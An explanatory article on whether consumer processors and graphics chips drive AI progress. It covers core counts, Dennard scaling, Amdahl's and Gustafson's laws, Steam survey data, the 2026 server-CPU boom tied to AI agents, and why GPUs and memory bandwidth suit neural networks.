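# Consumer processors and graphics chips as a driver of AI progress

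## Cores, graphics chips and the claim that they drive AI progress

Around 2005, manufacturers began putting several processor cores on home computer chips that had previously held one. In the early 2000s, the graphics chips that draw video games also became capable of doing arithmetic in bulk. Researchers then found that neural networks, the learning programs behind modern AI, ran very well on graphics chips, and many of the chips now in AI data centres descend from them. This history led to the common idea that consumer hardware drives AI progress. The idea has some truth to it, but it combines several claims about different chips, and some of them could be true while others are false.

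### The hardware

The central processing unit, or CPU, is a computer's main, general-purpose processor. A core is a unit of the CPU that runs its own stream of instructions. Each core has its own control logic (Ghose, *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures*, 2024), so an eight-core CPU can work on eight unrelated jobs at once. Eight is the most common number of cores among PC gamers. In the November 2026 edition of a monthly survey of users' machines by Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam, 29 percent had eight cores, 27 percent had six and 12 percent had four (IT之家, *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布*, 2026).

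Clock speed is the number of steps a core takes each second, measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of steps per second. UNIAN's *На каком ПК играет среднестатистический геймер в 2026 году* (2026) lists 2.3 to 2.69 GHz as the most common range in the Steam survey for August 2026. TweakTown gave the same range for Intel processors in July 2015, when the most common machine had two cores. The range probably reflects rated speeds, which modern chips far exceed in short bursts, so it understates what a new CPU can do. Still, over those eleven years the typical core count quadrupled while the typical clock speed stayed in the same range.

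A graphics processing unit, or GPU, applies the same operation to thousands of numbers at once. An ordinary 1920 by 1080 screen has about two million points, and a game must work out a colour for each many times a second, mostly by the same steps. In Michael Flynn's 1966 classification of parallel computers, which is the standard one, a GPU is a "single instruction, multiple data" machine and a multicore CPU is a "multiple instruction, multiple data" one. Vendors advertise GPU "cores" by the thousand, but these are simple arithmetic units, so comparing their number with the cores in an eight-core CPU makes no sense.

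A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is how many of them a chip can do each second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, can do up to 990 trillion FLOP/s. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use this figure in their cost estimates in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A person doing one operation a second would need about 31 million years to do what the chip can do in one second at its peak.

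The H100 figure holds only at 16-bit precision, meaning that each number is stored in 16 bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and 32 bits about four billion, but 16-bit numbers take half the space, and chips can usually process more of them per second. Two chips' FLOP/s figures are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same precision, and vendors' headline figures often refer to different ones.

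A processor's arithmetic units need data to work on. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a processor can read from or write to its memory each second. At 500 gigabytes (GB) a second, a round number for a gaming card, a GPU could read through 8 GB of data at most about 60 times a second, however fast its arithmetic.

VRAM is the memory on the graphics card, and it limits the size of model the card can hold. The most common amount in the Steam survey was 1 GB in July 2015 and 8 GB in November 2026, when 35 percent of machines had it. The 2026 figure is doubtful because the share of machines with 8 GB jumped by eight percentage points in a single month, and in August the most common amount had been 16 GB. IT之家 attributes the shift to a new generation of mainstream cards, but this is very unlikely, since the machines with 16 GB and 24 GB lost share at the same time. HotHardware had earlier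 given a better explanation for the high count of 16 GB machines. It said that many of them probably have integrated graphics, which use the computer's main memory, or that the survey counts main memory as VRAM.

### The AI words

A neural network consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that its makers adjust until the network gives good answers. A model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, twice the memory of the most common gaming card. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 4 GB and fits on the card but loses some accuracy.

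Training adjusts a model's parameters using large amounts of data. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips to run, while developers train the most advanced models on tens of thousands. Yet most AI computing goes into inference, because a popular model answers so many people.

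Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. An outside estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 chip running at 30 percent of its peak speed, a usual allowance for performance in practice, would need about 2,100 years to perform that many operations. Frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given date, have always been trained on very many chips working together, at least since the term came into use.

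### Why cores stopped getting much faster

For about thirty years, computers got faster without any effort from programmers. Part of the reason was Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Adding transistors would by itself have made chips run hotter, but in the early 1970s Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out that a transistor's power draw falls in proportion to its area as it shrinks. A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many transistors without running hotter.

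The arithmetic is short. The power that a switching circuit draws is proportional to its capacitance (roughly, how much charge each switch has to move per volt), to the clock speed, and to the square of the voltage:

P ∝ C × V² × f

In Dennard scaling, every dimension of a transistor shrinks by 30 percent, which cuts its area to about half. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their previous values, and because the smaller transistor switches faster, the clock speed can rise by a factor of about 1.4. Power per transistor therefore falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half, of its previous level. A new chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors and run 40 percent faster while drawing the same power.

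It depended on the voltage falling each time, and the voltage could not fall forever. A transistor needs a minimum voltage, called the threshold voltage, to switch on, and if designers set that threshold too low, current leaks through the transistor even when it is off. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) names leakage and the threshold voltage as the two things that Dennard's rule did not account for. With the voltage fixed, power per transistor is 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, which is about what it was before, so twice as many transistors draw twice the power. Even if the clock speed stays the same, the chip draws 40 percent more power than before.

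The effect on the market was abrupt. Intel reached 2 GHz in August 2001. In *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2005), the programmer Herb Sutter calculated that, on the earlier trend, Intel should have been selling a 10 GHz chip by early 2005. It was selling a 3.4 GHz chip instead. Intel had cancelled two processors in development, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004, and that autumn it also gave up its plans for a 4 GHz chip.

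Different authors date the turn from 2003 to 2006, depending on whether they look at clock speeds, which flattened first, or at the power of transistors. "Around 2005" is a reasonable middle estimate. Clock speeds still rose after that, but slowly. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) puts them at 3 GHz in 2008 and 5 to 6 GHz in 2022, at most a doubling in fourteen years, whereas in the 1990s they doubled every few years.

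Designers also sped up single cores by having them look ahead in the program for instructions that don't depend on one another and carry them out together. By the early 2000s, this method was also producing smaller improvements. Ghose describes it as needing a lot of extra hardware for little gain. Single-processor performance grew by about 50 percent a year from the mid-1980s to 2002, but by the late 2010s it was growing by only a few percent a year.

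Transistors were still getting smaller and more numerous, however, and manufacturers used the extra ones to add cores. The same power formula shows why. If two cores replace one fast core, and each runs 20 percent slower at a voltage 20 percent lower, each draws 0.8 × 0.64, or about half, of the original power. Together they draw about as much power as the single core did and do 1.6 times as much work. According to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), this gain requires the overhead of dividing the work to be small.

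That condition is the subject of Sutter's essay, which he posted in December 2004 and Dr. Dobb's Journal printed the following March. The "free lunch" of the title was the automatic speed-up that old programs got from new chips. It came from faster clocks, more work per clock tick and larger caches (small, fast memories on the processor itself), all of which helped programs that did one thing after another. Extra cores do not help such a program, because it runs on one core while the others sit idle. Sutter summed this up as "2 x 3GHz < 6 GHz". Even a program divided into parallel parts runs less than twice as fast on two cores, because the cores have to coordinate and some of the work has to happen in sequence. Amdahl's law quantifies the limit set by the sequential work.

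From then on, Sutter argued, programmers would have to rewrite their software for parallel cores if they wanted it to get faster. He thought most programs would be hard to adapt, but in the online Dr. Dobb's version of his essay, *A Fundamental Turn Toward Concurrency in Software*, he allows that a few rare kinds are naturally parallel. The arithmetic of neural networks turned out to be one of these exceptions, though Sutter was not writing about AI and his essay is not evidence that home CPUs contributed to it.

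### Five claims

Someone who says that consumer hardware drives AI progress may mean any of the following.

1. **Gaming cards made deep learning possible earlier.** Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, and this is a claim about its history. The usual exhibit is AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012. To test the claim one has to ask what researchers would have used, and when, if nobody had been selling cheap graphics cards to gamers.

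2. **Yearly improvement in chips accounts for much of AI's yearly progress.** Here the question is one of shares. Models also improve because companies buy more chips and because researchers find methods that need less computing for the same result. "Much" has to mean some fraction of the total.

3. **What people own at home decides how soon capabilities spread.** A person with a ten-year-old laptop can use a frontier model through a web browser, so as a claim about access in general this is plainly too strong. It is more plausible for models that people run themselves, whether for privacy, to save money or to be free of a company's restrictions.

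4. **Consumer sales pay for the chips AI uses.** This is about money, and the answer may depend on the year. Gamers could have paid for most of Nvidia's research in 2010 and for very little of it now.

5. **One can forecast AI's future from the price of home computing.** A forecast needs a stable relationship and nothing more. If the price of home computers and the abilities of AI moved together for some unrelated reason, the forecast would work even though the first four claims were all false. It could equally fail with all four true, say because spending on data centres had become the thing that mattered.

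The two claims are separate in practice as well as in logic. Sastry and colleagues attribute the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training, which is close to the first claim. But they also say that better value in GPUs cannot explain how fast training compute has grown since, which they attribute to investment in ever larger clusters of chips. That counts against a simple version of the second claim. The two findings are consistent, because a technology can open a field and then account for only part of its later growth.

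### Three kinds of chip

The claims also concern different hardware: CPUs, which have a few powerful cores; gaming GPUs, which people buy at retail for personal computers; and AI accelerators, which manufacturers sell to data centres for AI work. Accelerators include the H100, which descends from gaming GPUs, and the TPU, which Google designed for neural networks from the start.

An accelerator differs from a gaming card in more than price. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators must exchange data continually, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. Nvidia's standard system of eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, several times what a household socket can supply. The American export controls of October 2022 also distinguished between the two kinds of chip, stopping sales of the most advanced data-centre chips to China but leaving gaming chips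 unrestricted. Sastry and colleagues supported keeping consumer hardware out of such rules as far as possible, but warned that gaming chips were becoming powerful enough for some of the uses the controls were meant to prevent.

Evidence about one kind of chip does not carry over to another without an argument that connects them. The increase from two cores to eight in home CPUs is no reason to think that GPUs, or AI, improved at the same rate. A fall in the price of arithmetic on gaming cards may not occur in data centres, where the buyers, memory and profit margins are different. Progress in one chip can help another when they share a design, a factory or the software that programmers write for them, but this has to be argued case by case. The fifth claim needs such an argument most, because it uses the retail price of computers to predict what a data centre full of accelerators will be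 able to do.

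## How many cores home computers have, and what extra cores can do

Intel and AMD, which make most of the processors in Windows PCs, began selling dual-core desktop chips in spring 2005, and Intel released a four-core chip in November 2006. At that pace desktop chips would have had 16 cores by the end of 2009, but Intel's mainstream desktop line stayed at four for almost eleven years. *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the usual explanation, that Intel had no strong competitor until AMD recovered. AMD sold six-core chips from 2010, and in 2011 it released a chip advertised as having eight cores. But each pair of those cores shared circuits for decimal arithmetic, and the chip ran most games slower than Intel's four-core chips.

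AMD recovered with Ryzen, a line of processors launched in March 2017 with up to eight cores. The cheapest eight-core Ryzen cost $329, while Intel was charging over $1,000 for an eight-core chip. Intel moved its mainstream desktop line to six cores that October. AMD reached 16 cores in 2019 and Intel 24 in 2022, and according to HotHardware's *Nova Lake Leak* (2026), those were still the largest counts in September 2026. (Workstation chips have up to 96 cores, but they cost thousands of dollars.) Intel's count is not quite comparable to AMD's, because 16 of its 24 cores are smaller and slower, to save power and space.

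Larger chips are on the way, but neither company had put them on sale by early December 2026. Intel released an official teaser for its next desktop family, codenamed Nova Lake, on 1 December (Roach, *Intel teases next-gen Nova Lake CPUs as Intel Core Ultra Series 4*, 2026), and will probably give details in January. It has not confirmed any core counts (*Intel Teaser Confirms Core Ultra Series 4 Branding*, 2026). The leaked list in *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed* (Haslam, 2026) has 22 to 28 cores for the first models, which should arrive in February 2027. A 52-core model would come later that year. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Core Ultra 400 'Nova Lake' launch schedule leaks out* (2026) lists 16 fast cores, 32 efficient ones and 4 low-power ones for that model, with a power draw of up to 474 watts.

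AMD's next design is Zen 6. *AMD Docs Confirm AM5 Upgrade Path To Zen 6 Olympic Ridge* (Killian, 2026) reports that AMD's documentation lists Zen 6 desktop chips for its current socket. HotHardware expects these chips to have up to 24 cores. AMD has given no launch date.

### What people own

The largest chip on sale is a poor guide to the computers in people's homes. In the Steam survey, eight-core machines became the largest group only in July 2026, more than nine years after the first Ryzen, with 27.85 percent against 27.52 percent for six-core machines. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026) called eight-core machines "the new majority" in its headline, but 72 percent of users had some other number of cores. By November, the lead over six-core machines had grown to about two percentage points.

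The number of cores in home computers rose slowly. Dual-core chips were the most common in July 2015, and quad-cores then led for years. Six-core chips overtook quad-cores among Windows users in March 2022, according to Dexter's *Six-core CPUs are now more popular than quad-core chips on Steam*. With Mac and Linux machines included, quad-cores still led by 33.52 percent to 33.42 percent. In late 2025, six-core machines led eight-core ones by 29.36 percent to 25.98 percent, according to Club386's *Gaming PCs are finally catching up with consoles* (2025).

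Demand for cores is only part of the reason eight-core processors became the most common. AMD's most popular gaming chips, the X3D models, have a large extra cache that speeds up games, and the best-selling ones all have eight cores, according to Tom's Hardware. Many buyers chose them for the cache, even though they could have bought 16 cores.

A second set of figures comes from CPU-Z, a free program that identifies a computer's parts and lets users upload the result. On 1 November 2026, 25.5 percent of the machines listed on the site that collects these uploads had eight cores, 23.9 percent had six and 16.6 percent had four (valid.x86.fr, 2026). Machines with eight or more cores were a majority by less than two percentage points.

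Each sample is biased in a different way. Steam's covers people who play PC games and agree to take part, so it leaves out most office computers and many cheap laptops, which tend to have fewer cores. HotHardware's *AMD And Windows 11 Notch Big Steam Survey Gains To Start 2026* (2026) warns that it does not cover all Steam users either. Its results can also jump when the mix of countries changes, and PC Gamer attributed one such jump to an influx of Chinese-language users. CPU-Z attracts enthusiasts who want to show or check a new machine, which helps to explain why 4.1 percent of its uploads come from 24-core computers. It also attracts people with old machines. Two-core computers make up 8.2 percent of its sample, and 11.3 percent of the sample uses DDR3, a type of memory that most new PCs no longer used by about 2016. The typical machine in both samples has around eight cores, which is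 probably more than the average home computer has.

The doubling time is the number of years that passed divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the increase. The largest mainstream chip went from 2 cores to 24 in about 21.5 years. That twelvefold increase is 3.6 doublings, or one every six years. If Intel sells a 52-core chip in 2027, the doubling time will fall to just under five years. The most common core count on Steam went from 2 to 8 in the eleven years to July 2026, or one doubling every 5.5 years.

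These are averages of uneven growth, and the second depends heavily on its starting date. Counting from six cores, which were nearly tied for most common in March 2022, the most common count rose by a third by July 2026, a rate of one doubling in about ten years. Under Moore's law, transistor counts double about every two years, but manufacturers used most of the extra transistors for other things, such as larger cores, caches and built-in graphics.

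### How much faster a job gets

Suppose a job takes one hour on one core, and a fraction p of that hour goes to work that several cores can share. The remaining fraction, 1 − p, has to happen in sequence. On N cores the sequential part takes as long as before and the shared part takes p/N, so the whole job takes (1 − p) + p/N hours. The speed-up S is the old time divided by the new one:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

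This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who made the argument in 1967 in favour of single fast processors. If 95 percent of the work can be shared, then p is 0.95, and eight cores finish in 0.05 + 0.119 = 0.169 hours, which is 5.9 times faster. Sixteen cores are 9.1 times faster. With unlimited cores the shared part would take no time, but the three sequential minutes would remain, so the job can never run more than 20 times faster. At p = 0.5, which is generous for many everyday programs, the limit is 2 times faster, and eight cores are already 1.8 times faster.

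John Gustafson, then at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually run a bigger job instead of the same one. A weather service with a faster computer, for example, uses a finer grid and takes as long as before to produce a forecast. Gustafson therefore held the time fixed and asked how much more work gets done.

Take a run that lasts 60 minutes on 16 cores, of which 3 minutes are sequential and 57 are shared. A single core would need the same 3 minutes plus 16 × 57 = 912 minutes, or 915 in all. The speed-up is 915/60, or 15.25. In general:

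S = (1 − p) + pN

| Cores | Same job, less time (Amdahl) | Same time, bigger job (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.85 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 7.65 |
| 16 | 9.1 | 15.25 |
| 24 | 11.2 | 22.85 |
| 52 | 14.6 | 49.45 |

The two laws are consistent. In Gustafson's example, the sequential work takes 5 percent of the time on 16 cores, but only 3 of the 915 minutes, or 0.33 percent, on one core. With p = 0.9967, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 15.25. The laws rest on different assumptions about how people use computers and whether the sequential part stays small when the job grows.

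In AI, Amdahl's law applies when someone is waiting for a fixed task to finish. For example, an agent (an AI model that carries out a task by operating other software) writes a command, waits for the program to run, reads the output and writes the next command. If the programs take up a third of the total time and the model the rest, extra CPU cores can make the agent at most 1.5 times faster. Gustafson's law applies when doing more work is useful, such as preparing more training data, playing more practice games, or running a thousand agents at once for a thousand customers. However, it only measures the amount of work, and playing twice as many practice games doesn't necessarily make a model twice as good.

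Both formulas also assume that all cores are equally fast and never wait for data, so they overestimate the performance of desktop chips. Most of the cores in a 52-core Nova Lake would be slow. The cores would also share one connection to memory, which HotHardware suspects would severely limit their performance, because today's 16-core and 24-core chips already run some programs faster with faster memory.

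### What CPU cores do in AI

The most obvious use for extra cores is preparing data. Before a network can learn from a photograph, the computer has to read the file, decompress it, crop it and turn it into numbers. Text has to be cleaned and split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Extra CPU cores speed this up because each core can work on a different file. When AlexNet was trained in 2012, a CPU produced shifted and mirrored copies of the training pictures while the graphics cards trained on the previous batch, so the extra pictures added no training time. Adding cores stops speeding up training once they supply data as fast as the GPUs can use it.

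Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, needs far more CPU work. The model often trains inside a game or simulated world, which usually runs on CPU cores. In 2018, OpenAI trained a system to play the video game Dota 2 in a data centre, using 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores, or 500 cores for every GPU. The cores ran copies of the game in parallel, producing about 180 years of play a day, and the GPUs used this play to adjust the network. Running many copies at once is close to Gustafson's ideal case.

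In 2016, researchers at Google DeepMind trained networks to play Atari games on 16 CPU cores and no GPU. The networks beat the best earlier results in half the training time of methods that used a GPU. Each core played its own copy of the game and sent updates to a shared network. Home users could buy a 16-core desktop chip three years later, so in principle rising core counts put this kind of research within their reach. The opportunity was limited because the networks were tiny, and for some kinds of simulation it no longer exists. For example, Nvidia's Isaac Gym, released in 2021, runs both the robot physics and the network's training on the GPU.

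Game-playing programs use CPU cores to search. A chess program looks at its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, in a tree that branches at every step. With a fixed time for each move, extra cores let it look at more positions, as in Gustafson's argument, but some cores repeat each other's work, and each extra step of depth takes several times more computation than the one before. DeepMind tested one version of its Go program, AlphaGo, on 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs and a larger one on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The larger version, with over twenty times the hardware, won 77 percent of its games against the smaller.

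CPUs can also take over part of a model that is too big for the graphics card. The program keeps some of the parameters in the computer's main memory, and the CPU does the arithmetic for them. This makes it possible to run larger models at home, but slowly, usually because of the speed of the memory rather than the number of cores. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read all the parameters involved. Ordinary desktop memory (two channels of the type called DDR5-6000) delivers at most 96 GB a second, so with a 4 GB model a CPU can write at most 24 tokens a second, whether it has 8 cores or 52. The faster memory that Tom's Hardware expects Nova Lake to support would raise the limit to 32. Extra cores help more with reading a long prompt, because the processor can handle many of the prompt's tokens each time it reads the parameters.

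The newest use for extra cores is running the tools that agents call. An agent that writes software has to compile and test it, and one that plans a trip has to open web pages. These tools are ordinary programs of the kind CPUs have always run.

### Agents and the shortage of server chips

In 2026 this last use earned chipmakers a great deal of money. Intel (2026) reported third-quarter data-centre revenue of $7.3 billion, up 78 percent from a year earlier, its fastest growth in 15 years. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's data-centre revenue rose 97 percent to $8.5 billion. That figure includes AI accelerators, but Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled. She called agents "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". Even Nvidia now sells CPUs on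 their own, and it expects its CPU revenue to more than double in its fiscal year 2028, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Personal AI agents could plausibly increase demand for server CPU cores. *Meta Muse gives AMD a boost*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, describes how two such agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, give users a virtual machine, a slice of a server that behaves like a separate computer and can run for hours or days. Some of AMD's server chips have 192 cores, so one chip could hold 96 virtual machines with two cores each. A single agent gains little from more cores, by Amdahl's law, but a company with a million agents needs a million virtual machines. Some new data centres have as many CPUs as GPUs for this reason.

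Agents probably account for a large part of the boom in server CPUs, but nobody outside the companies that sell them can say how large. The claim comes mostly from executives of those companies and analysts who follow them, and none of the figures above separates sales for agents from other sales. *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) cites an executive at a company that builds systems with Intel's chips, who said his business customers were not yet building data centres for agents. He had not seen the shortages Intel was reporting either, and suspected that the largest cloud companies were taking everything Intel had left. Some of the revenue growth also reflects higher prices. *Intel confirms price hikes on select consumer and server CPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reported in July that Intel had raised the price of certain server processors by more than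 $1,000.

Very little of this demand has reached consumer chips. In the same quarter, Intel's PC group took in $8.1 billion, 5 percent less than a year earlier, and Intel forecast that PC chip sales would fall by another 20 percent in the next quarter. TechRadar's *AMD quietly grabs record share in servers and laptops* reported in August that desktop CPU shipments had dropped by more than 20 percent, though TechRadar also reported a jump in laptop chips. Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026) notes that Intel sees growing interest in "AI PCs". But an agent that runs in Meta's data centre uses Meta's cores, and its owner can reach it from a phone.

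The main effect of the boom on PC buyers so far is scarcity. Data centres are buying up memory chips, which makes PCs more expensive. Martin quotes Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, blaming memory prices for the slump in PC sales. Intel is also converting part of a factory in Oregon from laptop processors to server processors. An analyst in Business Today's *Intel is diverting chip making capacity to meet AI demand* (2026) expects data-centre CPU revenue to reach about seven times its 2025 level by 2031, and demand for PC processors to fall in 2026 and stay flat in 2027.

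AI demand may be delaying the next increase in home core counts. AMD launched Zen 6 in server chips first, which HotHardware's *Intel Nova Lake CPUs To Hit Desktops First With AVX-512* calls odd because AMD has almost always started with desktops. A well-known leaker on a Chinese forum claims that the desktop version will not appear before June 2027. Hardwareluxx's *Zen 6 mit TSMC N2X* reports that the leaker blames a switch to a manufacturing process that is not ready yet and the priority given to AI and server chips in the factories, but that AMD has confirmed neither reason. If the rumour is right, the gap between two generations of desktop Ryzen will be nearly three years, up from about 18 months in the past according to Cnews.cz's *Studená sprcha od AMD* (2026).

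### Whether home cores have made AI more capable

The rise in consumer core counts has had no measurable effect on AI in general. Intel's mainstream desktop chips stayed at four cores from 2006 to 2017, yet AlexNet, AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, all date from those years. This is rough evidence that home cores didn't matter much. It doesn't apply to CPUs in data centres, because Intel's server chips went from 4 to 28 cores over the same period. Google's 2012 network, the most famous that researchers trained on CPUs, used 16,000 cores in data centres.

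A good desktop core can do at most about 64 operations per clock tick at 32-bit precision, so eight of them at 5 GHz reach 2.6 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, the computation used to train GPT-4 would take about 250,000 years, compared with a million years on two such cores. A fourfold speedup is useful in a game or a video editor, but it doesn't make training a model of this size practical on a home computer's processor.

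Chess is the best exception. Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human player, runs on CPUs. Since 2013, its developers have tested proposed changes on processor time lent by volunteers, many of whom use their own computers. Testing a single change may take tens of thousands of games, because most improvements are too small to detect in fewer. A volunteer who replaces four cores with eight can play about twice as many games. Stockfish has gained several hundred rating points since 2013, mainly because of its programmers' work and the small neural network they added in 2020, but the programmers needed the games to tell good changes from bad ones.

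## Why graphics processors suit neural networks

Eight good desktop CPU cores can do about 2.6 trillion operations a second at 32-bit precision. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card released in 2025 for about $2,000, can do about 105 trillion. The card draws several times as much power as a desktop CPU, which explains part of the gap, but most of it comes from how the two chips use their transistors.

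A CPU core is designed to finish one sequence of instructions, called a thread, as fast as possible. Programs are full of branches, where the next instruction depends on a result that isn't ready yet. The core predicts which way the branch will go, continues along that path, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Memory is slow, so the core keeps recently used data in large caches. The prediction circuits and caches take up much of the chip and do none of the program's arithmetic.

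A GPU's processing blocks have no branch prediction, less cache than a CPU core and much lower clock speeds, according to InformIT's *GPU Programming and Streaming Multiprocessors*. A single thread therefore runs slowly on a GPU, but the GPU makes up for this by running many threads at once. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to GPU programming, a CPU runs a few tens of threads at once and a GPU runs thousands.

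### How a GPU runs a program

The programmer writes a short program that computes one result, such as the colour of one point on the screen. The GPU runs a copy of it, as a separate thread, for every result. The RTX 5090 has about 21,000 arithmetic units for this, according to Pallickara's university lecture *Graphics Processing Units*. These units are grouped into 170 blocks called streaming multiprocessors.

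A multiprocessor handles threads in groups of 32, called warps. It fetches and decodes each instruction once for the whole warp, and the 32 threads carry it out together on different numbers. Sharing one set of control circuits among 32 threads leaves more room on the chip for arithmetic.

Fetching a number from the card's memory took a warp 400 to 800 clock cycles on Nvidia's chips of 2013, according to Nvidia's *Programming Guidelines GPU Architecture* (2013). During the wait, the multiprocessor switches to another warp whose data has already arrived. Switching takes no time because every warp has its own storage on the chip, so the multiprocessor doesn't have to save or reload anything.

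This only works with enough threads. Suppose each warp does 60 cycles of arithmetic and then waits 600 cycles for memory. Each of the card's 680 instruction schedulers needs ten other warps to fill that wait, for a total of eleven warps, or 352 threads. The whole card needs about 240,000 threads. A game can easily supply that many because it has two million screen points to colour, but most ordinary programs cannot.

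### A layer is a matrix multiplication

Neural networks can also supply them. A typical layer takes a list of input numbers x₁ to xₙ and produces a list of outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the weights w are the layer's parameters:

yᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

The weights form a matrix, a table with one row per output. Multiplying that matrix by the list of inputs gives all the outputs. Each output depends only on the inputs and its own row of weights, so a GPU can compute the outputs in any order or all at once.

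Developers usually run many examples through the network together, in a batch, so the inputs also form a matrix. For a batch of 512 examples, a layer with 4,096 outputs computes about 2.1 million independent sums. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains that the software divides the matrix of results into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a group of threads.

Training needs the gradient, which is a list of how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The computer calculates it layer by layer, from last to first, which takes two more matrix multiplications per layer. The layers have to run in order because each one needs the previous one's outputs. But a large language model has only around a hundred layers, and each contains millions of sums.

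The transformer made language models much better suited to graphics processors. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, even in training. A transformer can process every position in a training text at once because the whole text is already known. It loses this advantage when it writes new text, because it must produce each word before it can predict the next.

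### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

A graphics processor needs both enough threads and enough data to keep its arithmetic units busy. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a job does for each byte it moves to or from memory.

To multiply two n-by-n matrices, a computer produces n² results, each from n multiplications and about n additions, for a total of 2n³ operations. It reads two matrices and writes one, which is 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes at 2 bytes each. The intensity is

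2n³ / 6n² = n/3

so for n = 8,192 it is about 2,730 operations per byte. Multiplying a matrix by a single list of n numbers takes 2n² operations and moves about 2n² bytes, almost all of them for the matrix. The intensity is about 1, however large the matrix is. In the first case the computer uses every number n times, and in the second it uses each weight once.

These figures are based on each number moving between memory and the chip only once. Real programs read some numbers several times because the chip's own storage is small, so the true intensity of a large multiplication is lower.

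A chip has a matching ratio, its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 1.555 trillion bytes, a ratio of about 201. A job with an intensity below 201 leaves some of the A100's arithmetic units waiting for data. In general:

speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (intensity × bandwidth)

This is the roofline model. On a graph of speed against intensity, the line climbs until it reaches the chip's peak and then runs flat, like the edge of a roof. Nvidia gives a formula for the intensity of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, from which one can work out how much of the A100's peak the layer could use at best:

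| Examples in the batch | Operations per byte | Highest possible share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 8 | 4% |
| 64 | 62 | 31% |
| 223 | 201 | 100% |
| 512 | 410 | 100% |

Programs must now do more arithmetic per byte read from memory to keep a graphics processor fully busy, because arithmetic speed has improved faster than memory bandwidth. The threshold was about 139 operations per byte for Nvidia's V100 of 2017 and is about 295 for the H100.

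### Why memory limits the speed of writing

A chatbot answering one person is in the top row of that table. As on a CPU, the chip must read all the parameters for every token, so the maximum speed is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model.

The RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 trillion bytes a second, according to Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*. A model with 32 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each (4 bits, plus a little extra for scaling factors) takes up 17.3 GB. One user can get at most

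1,800 / 17.3 ≈ 104 tokens per second

Reading the parameters takes 9.6 milliseconds per token. Each token also requires about two operations per parameter, or 64 billion in all, which the card's ordinary arithmetic units could do in 0.6 milliseconds. Those units are idle more than 90 percent of the time, so doubling their number would not raise the limit of 104 tokens per second. For this job, the card's main advantage over a CPU is its faster memory. Ordinary desktop memory, at 96 GB a second, would limit the same model to between five and six tokens per second.

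Measured speeds are consistent with this explanation, though they fall short of the limit. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) reports tests of a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits on an RTX 5090. The card averaged 154.7 tokens a second while writing 8,192 tokens, which was 75 percent of the theoretical limit. That limit accounts for the stored results of earlier tokens, which the chip also has to read and which grow with the length of the text. At 75 percent of its limit, the 32-billion-parameter model would write about 78 tokens a second.

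In the same tests, the card was much faster when the work could run in parallel. It processed a prompt of 8,192 tokens in about a third of a second, but took 53 seconds to write 8,192 tokens. Both jobs involve about the same amount of arithmetic, but the card has to read the parameters far less often for a prompt.

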